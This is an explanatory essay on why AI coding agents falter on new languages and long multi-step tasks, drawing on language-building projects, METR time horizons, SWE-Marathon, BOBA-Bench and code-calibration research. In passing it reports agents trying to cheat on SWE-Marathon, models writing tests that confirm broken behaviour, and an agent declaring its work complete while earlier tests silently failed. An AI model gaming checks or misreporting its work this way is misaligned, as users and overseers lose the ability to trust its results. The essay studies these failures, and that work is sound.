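Some rare languages have important uses. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) reports that COBOL supports 95% of cash-machine transactions and more than 40% of online banking systems, and that meteorologists and nuclear engineers use Fortran for weather forecasts and reactor safety analyses. Developers and business customers had told OpenAI that models often struggle with such languages, so the company built two evaluations.

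In the first, MultiLangBench, a model must build a database engine compatible with SQLite from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*). This result is impressive because a database engine is much bigger than any of the 80 problems in *EsoLang-Bench*.

The two benchmarks count success differently, however. MultiLangBench's figure is an average over tests, whereas Sharma and Chopra gave no credit for a program that failed even one test in six. If a program had an 87.4% chance of passing each of six tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass all six with this probability:

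0.874^6 ≈ 0.45

Tests of the same program are not independent, so the real figure would be higher. But a program can score 87.4% and still be one that few people would want to use. A bank could not use a database engine that got one in eight operations wrong, and a user who tried only a handful of queries might not notice the errors.

MultiLangBench also tests only unfamiliarity with the language, not with the program. SQLite is one of the most widely used programs in the world and its source code is public, so a model can recall how it works and express this in Fortran, much as Lattner thought Claude had translated parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Anyone can check the result by sending the same query to both databases and comparing the answers.

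OpenAI's second evaluation asks a model to move an existing COBOL program to another language without changing what it does. The old program is the reference implementation, and it may be the only reference. OpenAI points out that the original developers have often left, the documentation is incomplete, and important business rules survive only in the code. If the old program rounds interest payments in a strange way, the agent cannot determine whether this is a bug or a rule that a regulator once required. Preserving the rounding is safest, and it keeps the comparison between the old and new programs valid.

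### When the design itself is wrong

An agent that designs a new language also writes its interpreter or compiler, and has no existing one to compare it with. Running a program therefore shows only how the agent's implementation behaves. If the design contains a mistake, an implementation that follows it exactly will contain the same mistake.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a small language in which programmers don't have to write down types and can change stored values. Both features are popular, but they conflict. This is a textbook example, not one taken from a model's work.

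The first feature is type inference, in which the compiler works out the type of each expression by itself. An empty list, written `[]`, could be a list of whole numbers, words or anything else, so the compiler gives it the type list(α), where α stands for a type not yet known. When a definition's type contains an α that nothing else in the program determines, the compiler allows α to be a different type each time the defined name is used. Specialists call this step generalisation and write the result with the symbol ∀, which means "for every". It allows a programmer to write one function that reverses lists of any kind.

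The second feature is the reference cell, a container whose contents the program can replace. The expression `ref v` creates a cell that contains v, `c := w` replaces the contents of the cell c with w, and `!c` reads them. If v has type T, then `ref v` has type cell(T). A program may put only values of type T into a cell(T), and reading the cell always gives a value of type T.

Now consider this program, in which `first` takes the first item of a list and `+.` adds two floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part):

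```
let box = ref []
box := [7]
print (first(!box) +. 0.5)
```

The compiler checks the first line as follows:

[] : list(α)

ref [] : cell(list(α))

box : ∀α. cell(list(α))

Nothing determines α, so the compiler generalises in the last step. In the second line, it sets α to integer, so `box` is a cell containing a list of integers, and assigning [7] to it is legal. In the third line, it sets α to float, the type of floating-point numbers, so `!box` is a list of floats, and adding 0.5 to its first item is legal. The compiler therefore accepts the whole program.

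When the program runs, there is only one cell, and it contains the integer 7. An implementation that labels every value with its type would stop with an error at this point. But suppose the compiler relies on its type checker and stores both integers and floats as bare 64-bit patterns. Then the program reads the bits of the integer 7 as a float, which in the standard format is about 3.5 × 10^−323. It adds 0.5 and prints 0.5, where the programmer expected either 7.5 or an error about mixing number types.

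The mistake is in the rule for definitions, which generalises the type of a cell. The program can then write to the cell under one choice of α and later read from it under another. Generalisation and cells are each sound without the other. For example, it is safe to generalise the type of the empty list, because the list never changes and is a list of every type.

The usual fix is the value restriction, which Andrew Wright proposed in 1995 and the language Standard ML adopted in its 1997 revision. The compiler generalises a definition only if its right-hand side is already a value, such as a constant, a function or an empty list, with nothing left to compute. The expression `ref []` is not a value, since running it creates a new cell. The compiler therefore treats α as a single type that is not yet known. The second line of the program determines that α is integer, so the compiler rejects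 the third line.

The restriction also rejects some harmless programs, in which the right-hand side needs computing but creates no cell. Programmers can usually avoid this by rewriting the definition as an explicit function. Language designers accepted this drawback because the rule is simple and they could prove that it works.

An agent's ordinary tests could easily miss the flaw. Tests of generalisation would reverse lists of numbers and lists of words, tests of cells would store an integer and read it back, and all of them would pass. The flaw appears only when a program creates a cell without fixing its type and then uses it at two types, which people rarely do on purpose. Comparing the compiler with the design document wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because the two agree.

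A capable model would probably avoid this trap, because many books and manuals describe it. The worry is combinations of features that nobody has written about yet. A designer who adds a new feature to a language has to consider how it interacts with everything already there, and the more original the design is, the less past examples help.

### Three languages that people built with models

Few people have published accounts of designing a programming language with a model, and the three projects below differ a lot in how much of their design was new.

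Geoffrey Huntley had Claude work for three months on a language like Google's Go, but with Gen Z slang for keywords. Willison, in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, calls the result, Cursed, a substantial project, with 1,198 recorded changes. In Cursed, `slay` declares a function, `sus` declares a variable, and `damn` returns a result. The language has both an interpreter and a compiler that produces programs for macOS, Linux and Windows. Claude wrote it in C, then ported it to Rust and then to Zig. Huntley put the cost at about $5,000 per compiler and $14,000 in total.

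Huntley calls the language cursed in its vocabulary, in how it was built and in how cheap it was. He is remarking on how strange it is that the project was possible, which is little evidence of whether the compiler is correct. The test suite includes more than 17 exercises typical of job interviews, such as binary search, so ordinary small programs evidently run. The design was also mostly finished before Claude started. Where Cursed follows Go, anyone can translate a program back into Go and check whether it behaves the same way.

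*What I learned (the hard way) Building a Memory Safe Programming Language* describes the programmer cuzzo's six months of part-time work on CLEAR, a language that was supposed to resemble Rust but be safer and more intuitive. A memory-safe language guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory it has no right to use. Language models did most of the work, mainly through OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

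cuzzo is enthusiastic about them and considers the project impossible without them. But the verdict on their reliability is blunt: they get close quickly and are bad at "being actually correct" on their own. They didn't keep to the design principles. They often wrote tests that confirmed broken behaviour, like the test that expects [1, 2] when the user wanted [1, 2, 2]. The worst mistake, in cuzzo's view, was to let the models build a messy first version in the hope that they could restructure it later. Firm rules for the design at the start would have saved about two thirds of the trouble.

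cuzzo found the models mediocre at language design but useful for criticising cuzzo's own ideas, several of which turned out not to work when a model pointed out a flaw. The article ends by saying that CLEAR competes with Rust and Go on speed in concurrent programs and "nearly works", but it doesn't say which parts fail. If the memory-safety guarantee is among them, CLEAR fails at its main purpose, because a guarantee with unknown exceptions is of little use to a programmer.

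The third project ran with no supervision. In *Astra for Coding* (September 2026), Armin Ronacher, who created Flask, a popular Python tool for building websites, reported an experiment in which he asked GPT-6 Astra for a version of Python with virtual threads and lexical scoping. Virtual threads use so few resources that a program can run huge numbers of them at once, and each can wait without holding up the others. Lexical scoping would confine a variable to the block of code that defines it, whereas in today's Python a variable first defined inside a loop still exists after the loop ends.

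Ronacher let the model organise everything, including its notes and a team of subagents (other agents that it started). He switched it off after 35 hours. By then it had added a net 75,000 lines of code in 79 commits (saved sets of changes), and the agents had exchanged about 1,400 messages. Ronacher gives the usage as around 4 billion tokens in one place and around 1 billion in another. The lower figure would cost about $1,200 at OpenAI's prices. He concluded that the experiment produced "absolutely nothing of value". In similar experiments, earlier OpenAI models had stopped sooner and left imperfect but understandable software.

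### Bad code and bad design in Ronacher's experiment

Ronacher published long extracts of the code, so readers can judge what kind of failure this was. Nearly everything he objects to is a fault in the code rather than the language.

Some of the faults are stylistic. The agents wrote tests with almost no spacing and put several commands on one line, unlike the existing Python source code. Ronacher suspects that OpenAI trained the model to save tokens in its tool requests and that this carried over to code meant for people. He found that two of the tests used 10% fewer tokens when cramped than when properly formatted. Cramped code can be correct, but it is harder for a human to check.

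Other faults make future errors more likely. One module keeps its helper functions in a list and calls them by number, so `_task_accelerator[6]` registers one kind of task and `_task_accelerator[8]` registers another. If a later agent inserts an item near the start of the list, every number after it refers to the wrong function. Another part of the program began as a testing aid, with operations numbered from 0 to 72. Shortly before Ronacher ended the run, code outside the tests started to depend on it.

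The extracts also contain a small oversight that he doesn't mention. In Python's source code, the function that compares two objects returns 1 for true, 0 for false and −1 if the comparison fails. The new code that splits a program into words and symbols calls this function five times but checks for −1 only once. Elsewhere it treats a failed comparison as false. This probably does no harm here, because the code compares simple positions in a file, but the same oversight can introduce silent errors into an interpreter.

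Only one extract contains much detail about the new language's rules, and in it the agent was careful. Python can evaluate a variable's annotation, a note about its type, long after the line that contains it has run. With lexical scoping, the interpreter has to store the variables of the surrounding block for an annotation inside a loop. On each new iteration, it replaces the stored variables one by one. Discarding an old variable can trigger clean-up code, and if that code reads the annotation halfway through the replacement, it will get one new variable and one old one. The agent noticed this, added an operation that keeps all the old variables until the new ones are in place, and wrote a test for it.

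Like the cell with two types, this problem comes from two features that are each reasonable but interfere with one another. The agent found it without help, but may have missed others in the 75,000 lines. Ronacher does not judge the design of the language, and the extracts are too short to show whether the design made sense as a whole. His experiment is good evidence that an unsupervised agent can produce a large amount of code that an expert won't accept, but much weaker evidence that the agent designs languages badly.

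None of the three projects had a control, such as the same task given to a team of human programmers, a different model or the same model with closer supervision. Huntley worked with the Claude models of 2025, cuzzo still felt like a novice at language design after six months, and Ronacher deliberately gave no guidance and calls prompting a model this way stupid. People also write mostly about projects that went surprisingly well or badly. The cases show that such results are possible, but we can't tell from them how common they are.

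### A new idea that anyone could check

Language models can produce new ideas, so a lack of them does not explain why models are unreliable on new tasks. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Researchers had used the hypothesis for years to argue that many computing problems are hard.

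The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. An instance consists of n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", with at most three variables in each. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods exist, but all those known before October took time that grew like c^n for some number c above 1. The hypothesis said that for some fixed c above 1, no method can solve every instance in fewer than c^n steps. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For any c above 1, it therefore takes fewer than c^n steps once n is large enough.

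No model could have copied this algorithm from its training data, because nobody had found it before. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the result came with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Models from two companies thus found an idea that experts had missed. One success doesn't show how many other attempts failed, but an incorrect proof does little damage because Lean rejects it.

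Unlike the language projects, work on the hypothesis could be checked against a short, precise statement that people wrote down long before any model worked on it. Once Lean had accepted a proof that the statement is false, nobody needed to trust the model or read its account of its work. For a new language, someone has to write down which errors its type checker must rule out before a proof checker can decide whether the type checker does so. With the flawed language above, an attempt to prove that accepted programs never confuse two types would fail at the rule for definitions, before anyone had written a program in the language.

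## How mistakes accumulate over long tasks

A new programming language is hard to get right because there is no accepted version to compare it with. A long task can go wrong even when each part is familiar and easy, because every part has to be right.

### Small failure rates multiply

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happens at the others. The probability that it gets all of them right is p^n. Over 20 steps, two agents that look almost equally good end up far apart:

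0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

0.94^20 ≈ 0.29

The first agent finishes just over half of such tasks without a mistake, and the second fewer than a third. Someone who checked ten steps from each agent would probably see at most one mistake from either, and could not tell which was better. An agent would have to get 99.7% of its steps right to finish 95% of 20-step tasks.

The formula counts only runs with no mistakes. Mistakes after the first don't change the result, so it is the same whether the first mistake is harmless or ruins all the work after it. Runs in which the agent goes back and fixes its mistakes aren't counted either.

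In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to the length of a task. In this model, an agent runs a constant risk of failing for every minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its chance on a task of length t is:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, set S(t) to 0.8 and take logarithms:

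t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks should therefore complete 80% of tasks that take a little over three hours. For a 99% success rate, the tasks would have to be only 0.0145 times as long as the ten-hour tasks, or just under nine minutes.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes measurements that can be compared with this model. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes.

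METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the average time of those who succeed as its length. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve relating success rate to task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve gives success rates of 50% and 80%.

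Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons taken from METR's data file in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Claude's C Compiler, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would have been nearly four hours. Assuming a constant failure rate also overpredicts the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 (95 minutes predicted, 49 measured) and GPT-5.2 (114 predicted, 66 measured).

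This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent given tasks of 90 minutes to three hours always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an average success rate of 50% can therefore fail every time on many tasks, however carefully it works.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another departure from the constant-rate model. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside this range. The model is a useful warning about long tasks, but nobody can use it to calculate how reliable an agent will be on a particular job.

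The horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and the best models already solve nearly all of its tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors had much less effect on the estimated speed of progress, changing the horizons' doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

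Newer models still have this problem. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be graded automatically. The people whose completion times were used to measure task length were new to each task, so someone who already knows the project might finish a 12-hour task much faster.

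### Scores on very large jobs

SWE-Marathon tests agents on 20 tasks that are far longer than METR can measure reliably. Each would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In one task, the agent writes a C compiler in Rust, which the benchmark compares with GCC in 896 tests. The top score in June 2026 was under 30%. Desai and colleagues had tested 13 combinations of model and harness, running each five times on every task. Developers have since released successors to the models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

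Desai and colleagues examined 526 failures. The agent submitted code that did not work in 42% of them, ran out of time in 31%, and tried to cheat in more than half of the rest. All but two of the failures showed signs of inadequate checking, so better tests by the agent might have exposed the fault before it submitted.

Some agents also got stuck. One made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With the harness Terminus 2, none of the 71 runs in which an overlong conversation was condensed succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have removed information the agents needed, but agents also have longer conversations when they are already struggling.

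*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) presents 69 long programming tasks, each divided into 5 to 15 steps. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it version by version to Lua 5.5. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous step. Some upgrades change behaviour the agent has already implemented. For example, Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for integers, which changes the results of some calculations.

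The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step of a task in 18.5% of its attempts. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model passed every step. Version upgrades were the hardest kind of task, with 16 of 20 unsolved.

Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps. If each step had independently had that chance of success, the model would have completed about 1% of eight-step tasks (0.568^8 ≈ 0.01). It did much better because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Raising an average success rate to the power of the number of steps can therefore give too low an estimate when some tasks are easier than others.

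Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one. Earlier mistakes may cause later ones, but the gap has two other possible explanations. A difficult task is likely to contain several difficult steps. Most of the tests for a step also check earlier behaviour, so a single fault that the agent never repairs can fail every step after it. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require starting agents on each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

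### Twenty requests with nobody checking

Cuadron and Gupta did run that kind of comparison in BOBA-Bench, also published in November 2026. Its possible requests came from changes that the developers of 140 Python projects had made to code and tests together. The new tests had to fail before the change and pass after it. A language model described the required behaviour from the tests, without seeing the developers' code. Three other models then compared the description with the tests, and all three had to accept it.

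There are 280 chains, each made of 20 consecutive requests. A typical request has a description of about 500 words, and the developers' own solution changed 73 lines. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, along with the code as it left it after the previous request. It may write and run any number of tests. When it submits, the harness runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, but the agent is not shown the results or told that the requests form a chain. It then receives the next request, whether or not its solution passed.

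Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, the final code passed all the hidden tests in 51% of attempts at chains, compared with 95% for single requests. The average for chains fell to 39% when counting only attempts in which every request succeeded immediately and nothing that worked later broke.

The strict score is the one to compare with the arithmetic, because p^n also counts only flawless runs. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta calculated how often a chain that had been flawless so far failed at the next request. They called this rate h and worked out (1 − h)^20. These are the results for six of the ten models on their first attempts:

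| Model | Final code passes every test | No failure at any point | Predicted by (1 − h)^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 51.1% | 53.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 27.5% | 28.7% |

Opus 5.5's rate of first failure was roughly 3% per request and Opus 4.8's was roughly 6%, close to the 97% and 94% agents in the example above. The accumulation of such failures over a chain explains most of the gap between success on single requests and success on chains. Even if mistakes never made later requests harder, an agent that gets 95% of requests right would complete 20 in a row without a failure only 36% of the time. The models' final scores are higher than that because they sometimes repaired earlier faults without being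 told about them.

The close match between the last two columns is weaker evidence for a constant failure rate than it appears. Cuadron and Gupta estimated h from the same chains they then used it to predict, and the formula gives a similar answer even when the rate changes a lot. GPT-6 Astra's rate doubled from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five, but the prediction was off by only 2.9 percentage points.

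Different models also tended to fail in the same places. All ten models completed 46 of the chains on their first attempt, and none completed another 44. If each model had failed at random at its own rate, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failure came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. Most failures therefore seem to come from particular requests that are difficult for many models, rather than from a small risk of error on every request.

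Some of those requests may have been unfair. A model that reran many of the failures attributed 795 of the 4,787 (about one in six) to the hidden tests, for instance because a test was stricter than the description. No human checked these classifications, and nearly all of the requests it re-examined were possible to pass, since another model or another attempt had passed them. Still, the true failure rates are probably somewhat lower than reported.

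### What a missed mistake does to the next request

The arithmetic does not show whether mistakes cause further mistakes. To find out, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same kind of request starting from three kinds of existing code.

Agents started with code that had passed all its hidden tests, written either by the project's developers or by the agent itself with as many retries as it needed. They succeeded on the next request almost equally often with either kind of code. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged about one point higher with human code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points in favour of human code to 0.8 points in favour of the agent's own. The comparison leaves out cases in which the agent never produced a passing version, so easier projects are probably overrepresented.

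The third kind of code contained a silent miss from the previous request. Cuadron and Gupta let the agent continue and counted only failures in the new request's own tests, so the earlier miss could not be counted twice. Failures rose by an average of 18 points across five models.

Part of this rise could have come from the requests, because difficult ones may occur close together. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave three of the models exactly the same requests again, but this time on the developers' correct code. The table gives the share of requests that failed:

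| Model | After a success | After a silent miss | Same requests as after a miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Harder requests cannot explain the difference between the last two columns, which is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. For Fable 5, harder requests account for about half of the original gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the remainder runs from −2 to 20, so there may be no effect. The effect is clear for the other two models.

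Faulty code alone was apparently enough to mislead three models. In these experiments the agent continued the conversation in which it had made the mistake, which might have kept it committed to a wrong idea. But the three models did no better when they tried the next request on the same code in a fresh conversation.

Faults also tended to last. Of the 12,401 hidden tests that failed at some point in the ten models' first attempts, only 27% passed again later in the chain, usually within one or two requests. An agent that has not repaired a fault by then will probably never find it.

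### How agents break their own work

In 44% of the BOBA-Bench chains that failed, the first failure included a regression, meaning that the agent broke something that had worked before. Most of the regressions affected behaviour that the agent had added itself, typically three requests earlier. Carlini had also seen new features break old ones towards the end of work on Claude's C Compiler.

Cuadron and Gupta trace one case in detail, from work on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function to change how the program treats it. Two of them, `argument` and `option`, describe the inputs of a command. Either of these, used alone, was also supposed to register the function as a command. GPT-5.6 wrote this correctly.

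Request 9 was to let programmers use all three decorators on one function. The description did not mention what should happen when someone uses `argument` or `option` alone. GPT-5.6 considered this and searched the project's history for behaviour that it should preserve. It had added the decorators itself in the latest commit, while working on request 8, but no longer remembered doing so. It saw that they were new in that commit and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve".

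GPT-5.6 then changed `argument` and `option` so that they only stored information for the third decorator, `command`, to use. The new feature worked, all 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, and GPT-5.6 reported that implementation and validation were complete. But two hidden tests from request 8 now failed, and they were still failing at the end of the chain. Five of the ten models handled the request correctly on their first attempt.

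The agents ran some kind of test before 97% of their submissions, but this rarely gave them a warning. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the new request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, versus 8.6% for all submissions. In nearly two fifths of first failures, all the new request's hidden tests passed and only older behaviour broke, so a grader that checked only the new feature would have approved the work.

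The benchmark's own design contributed to some regressions. In a library for the data-modelling language LookML, Fable 5 followed an early request to write certain names without a colon. The project's visible tests still required the colon, because the updated tests were hidden. Two requests later, Fable 5 noticed that the old tests were failing and put the colon back "so all tests pass", which undid its earlier work. In a normal project, the developers would have updated the visible tests along with the code, and the agent would have had no reason to make this change.

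Starting each request in a new conversation probably contributes to the failures too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent kept one conversation throughout a chain. Fable 5 got through all 20 requests in 66% of those chains, compared with 36% that were free of failures when each request started a new conversation. The figures were 52% and 36% for GPT-6 Astra, and 48% and 33% for Kimi K3. The two versions also differed in other ways, including some model settings, so the gaps can't be attributed to the conversations alone. But they suggest that many regressions happen because the agent no longer has access to its earlier commitments, and that people who give an agent a series of related requests should keep the old ones where it can read them.

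### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much help an agent needs to recover. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, they gave the agent the description again with a short message. They told it that an external check had failed and asked it to fix the code, but gave no hint about what was wrong. The agent had one repair attempt before the next request.

This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was too small to distinguish from chance. But the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because an agent that has to repair code in a fresh conversation must first work out what it did.

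A successful repair removed most or all of the harm. In the experiments that continued a single conversation, agents failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after repairing a silent miss, and 23% to 31% of the time after failing to repair one. The misses that agents repaired may have been less serious, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of its misses when the messages it received were more specific. When told only that something was wrong, it repaired 17% in one round and 29% after up to four such messages. When the message also named the failing tests, it repaired 45% in one round. Naming the failing tests is like a user reporting that a command has disappeared from the menu, rather than only that the program doesn't work.

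The message still helps when it is occasionally wrong. In a separate experiment on 100 chains with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the harness also rejected some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half cancelled most of the message's benefit.

In all these experiments, however, hidden tests triggered the message, so every fault they covered was reported. Someone who tries out a program by hand will overlook some faults, and review by a second model is a poor substitute for the tests, since the models in BOBA-Bench judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. The agents made the 8-point gain with better information about their mistakes than most users will have.

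### Messy code or unnoticed mistakes

A competing explanation for why agents do badly on long tasks is that they write messy code and then struggle to change it. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark from March 2026, measures how the quality of an agent's code declines as the agent keeps extending it. According to Zeng and colleagues, it has 36 Python problems with 196 checkpoints, and the agent starts each problem from an empty folder and builds on its own code at every checkpoint.

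When code gets worse and agents fail more often in the same runs, SlopCodeBench's design cannot show whether the messy code caused the failures. Later checkpoints may simply be harder, and unnoticed mistakes carry forward together with the messy code. The benchmark's results also contain signs of broken behaviour. Cuadron and Gupta list the best scores as 14.8% when a checkpoint must pass all earlier tests as well as its own, and 28.1% when the earlier tests don't count.

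CodeThread directly tests one of these factors, whether agents' code is harder to work with than human code. It gives agents a follow-up problem to solve in code that either a human or an agent wrote, so any difference in their results must come from the existing code. It does not show what happens when that code contains a mistake that nobody has noticed.

BOBA-Bench varies both factors, and its results favour unnoticed mistakes as the explanation. Agents' code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a starting point as human code, but code that had failed them was much worse. Passing code also did not become clearly harder to build on as more of it accumulated. For the five models that Cuadron and Gupta tested first, the difference between agent and human code showed no steady trend when measured after 4, 9 and 14 requests.

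These results come from small projects, though. The median project had 424 lines of code when its first chain began, so an agent could read all of it before making a change, however untidy it was. Claude's C Compiler is more than 200 times as large. Code that calls its helper functions by number, as in Ronacher's experiment, could do far more damage in a project too large for any agent to read in full.

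The requests in each chain were also loosely connected. Only 29% used a function, class or module that the request just before them had introduced, and the longest line of such dependencies in a typical chain was six requests. In a compiler, almost everything depends on the parts that read the source code and work out its types, so an early mistake in those parts could affect far more of the later work.

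The two explanations may also be connected. When code is repetitive or badly organised, an agent is more likely to miss the consequences of a change and make a mistake without noticing. This would fit GPT-6 Astra's rising failure rate in chains that were still free of mistakes, since no earlier failure could have caused the rise. The rise would also fit a simpler explanation, that later requests are harder because the project has more behaviour to preserve.

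## How well models judge whether their code is right

Unnoticed mistakes would do less harm if an agent could identify which of its submissions were doubtful, even without finding the bug. If it gave some patches (sets of changes to a program) a 95% chance of being right and others 40%, and those figures were reliable, users would know which patches to check most carefully.

### Measuring calibration

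A model is well calibrated if, of all the patches to which it gives a 70% chance of passing, about 70% pass. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort N forecasts into bins by stated confidence. They find the gap between the pass rate and the average confidence in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. If bin b contains n_b forecasts, the formula is:

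ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |pass rate in b − average confidence in b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each forecast p_i with its outcome y_i, which is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Zero is the best possible result on both measures. Suppose an agent gives ten patches a 90% chance, and six of them pass. It gives another ten a 60% chance, and five pass. The calibration error is:

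ECE = (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.9| + (10/20) × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.20

A patch that the model gives a 90% chance of passing has a Brier score of 0.1² = 0.01 if it passes and 0.9² = 0.81 if it fails. A patch given a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it passes and 0.36 if it fails.

Brier = (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.295

Of the 20 patches, 11 passed, so the base rate is 55%. Predicting 55% for every patch would give a Brier score of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, which is better than the agent's.

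Someone who gave every patch the same confidence, equal to the share of patches that are correct (the base rate), would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero despite knowing nothing about any particular patch. *Quality and Trust in LLM-generated Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) warns that ECE can mislead for this reason and recommends comparing a model's Brier score with the score from always stating the base rate.

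An agent's stated confidence can also be useful when the numbers are wrong, as long as it ranks patches well. For example, an agent might report 99% confidence in patches that pass 90% of the time and 95% confidence in patches that pass 20% of the time. Both figures are too high, the second by far, but a user who has noticed the pattern knows to check every patch marked 95%.

Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The 20 patches in the example form 11 × 9 = 99 pairs of one passing and one failing patch. The agent ranks 30 of these pairs correctly and ties on 49, so its AUROC is 54.5/99 ≈ 0.55, which means its confidence is barely better than random guessing at identifying which patches work.

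### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can estimate its confidence in a program by averaging or multiplying the **probabilities of the tokens** it chose, but the two methods give very different results. If a program has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.99 and the product is about 0.007.

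Token probabilities measure how predictable the code was to the model, not how likely the program is to work, and wrong code can be predictable. For example, `sorted(set(xs))` is ordinary Python, but it is a faulty sorting function because it drops duplicates. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared average token probabilities on 164 short problems. For the older open model CodeLlama, the average was 0.962 in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. The gap was wider among the least confident tenth of tokens, at 0.703 against 0.651, but passing and failing programs still overlapped heavily.

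A second source is **agreement among samples**. The model writes several programs for the same request, and its confidence is high if they agree. Different sequences of tokens can mean the same thing, as *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) explains, so comparing the programs' text would not work. Running them and comparing what they do is a natural alternative, and *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) criticises general-purpose methods for ignoring it. Sampling takes a lot of compute, though, and several programs can agree because they share one misreading of the request.

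The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence in its code is to ask it for a percentage or a true-or-false verdict. For a verdict, the confidence figure is the probability that the model assigned to the word "True". The answers depend on how the question is worded, according to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). But users of commercial agents may have no other option. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that most companies don't reveal token probabilities, and that sampling every step of a long run several times costs too much.

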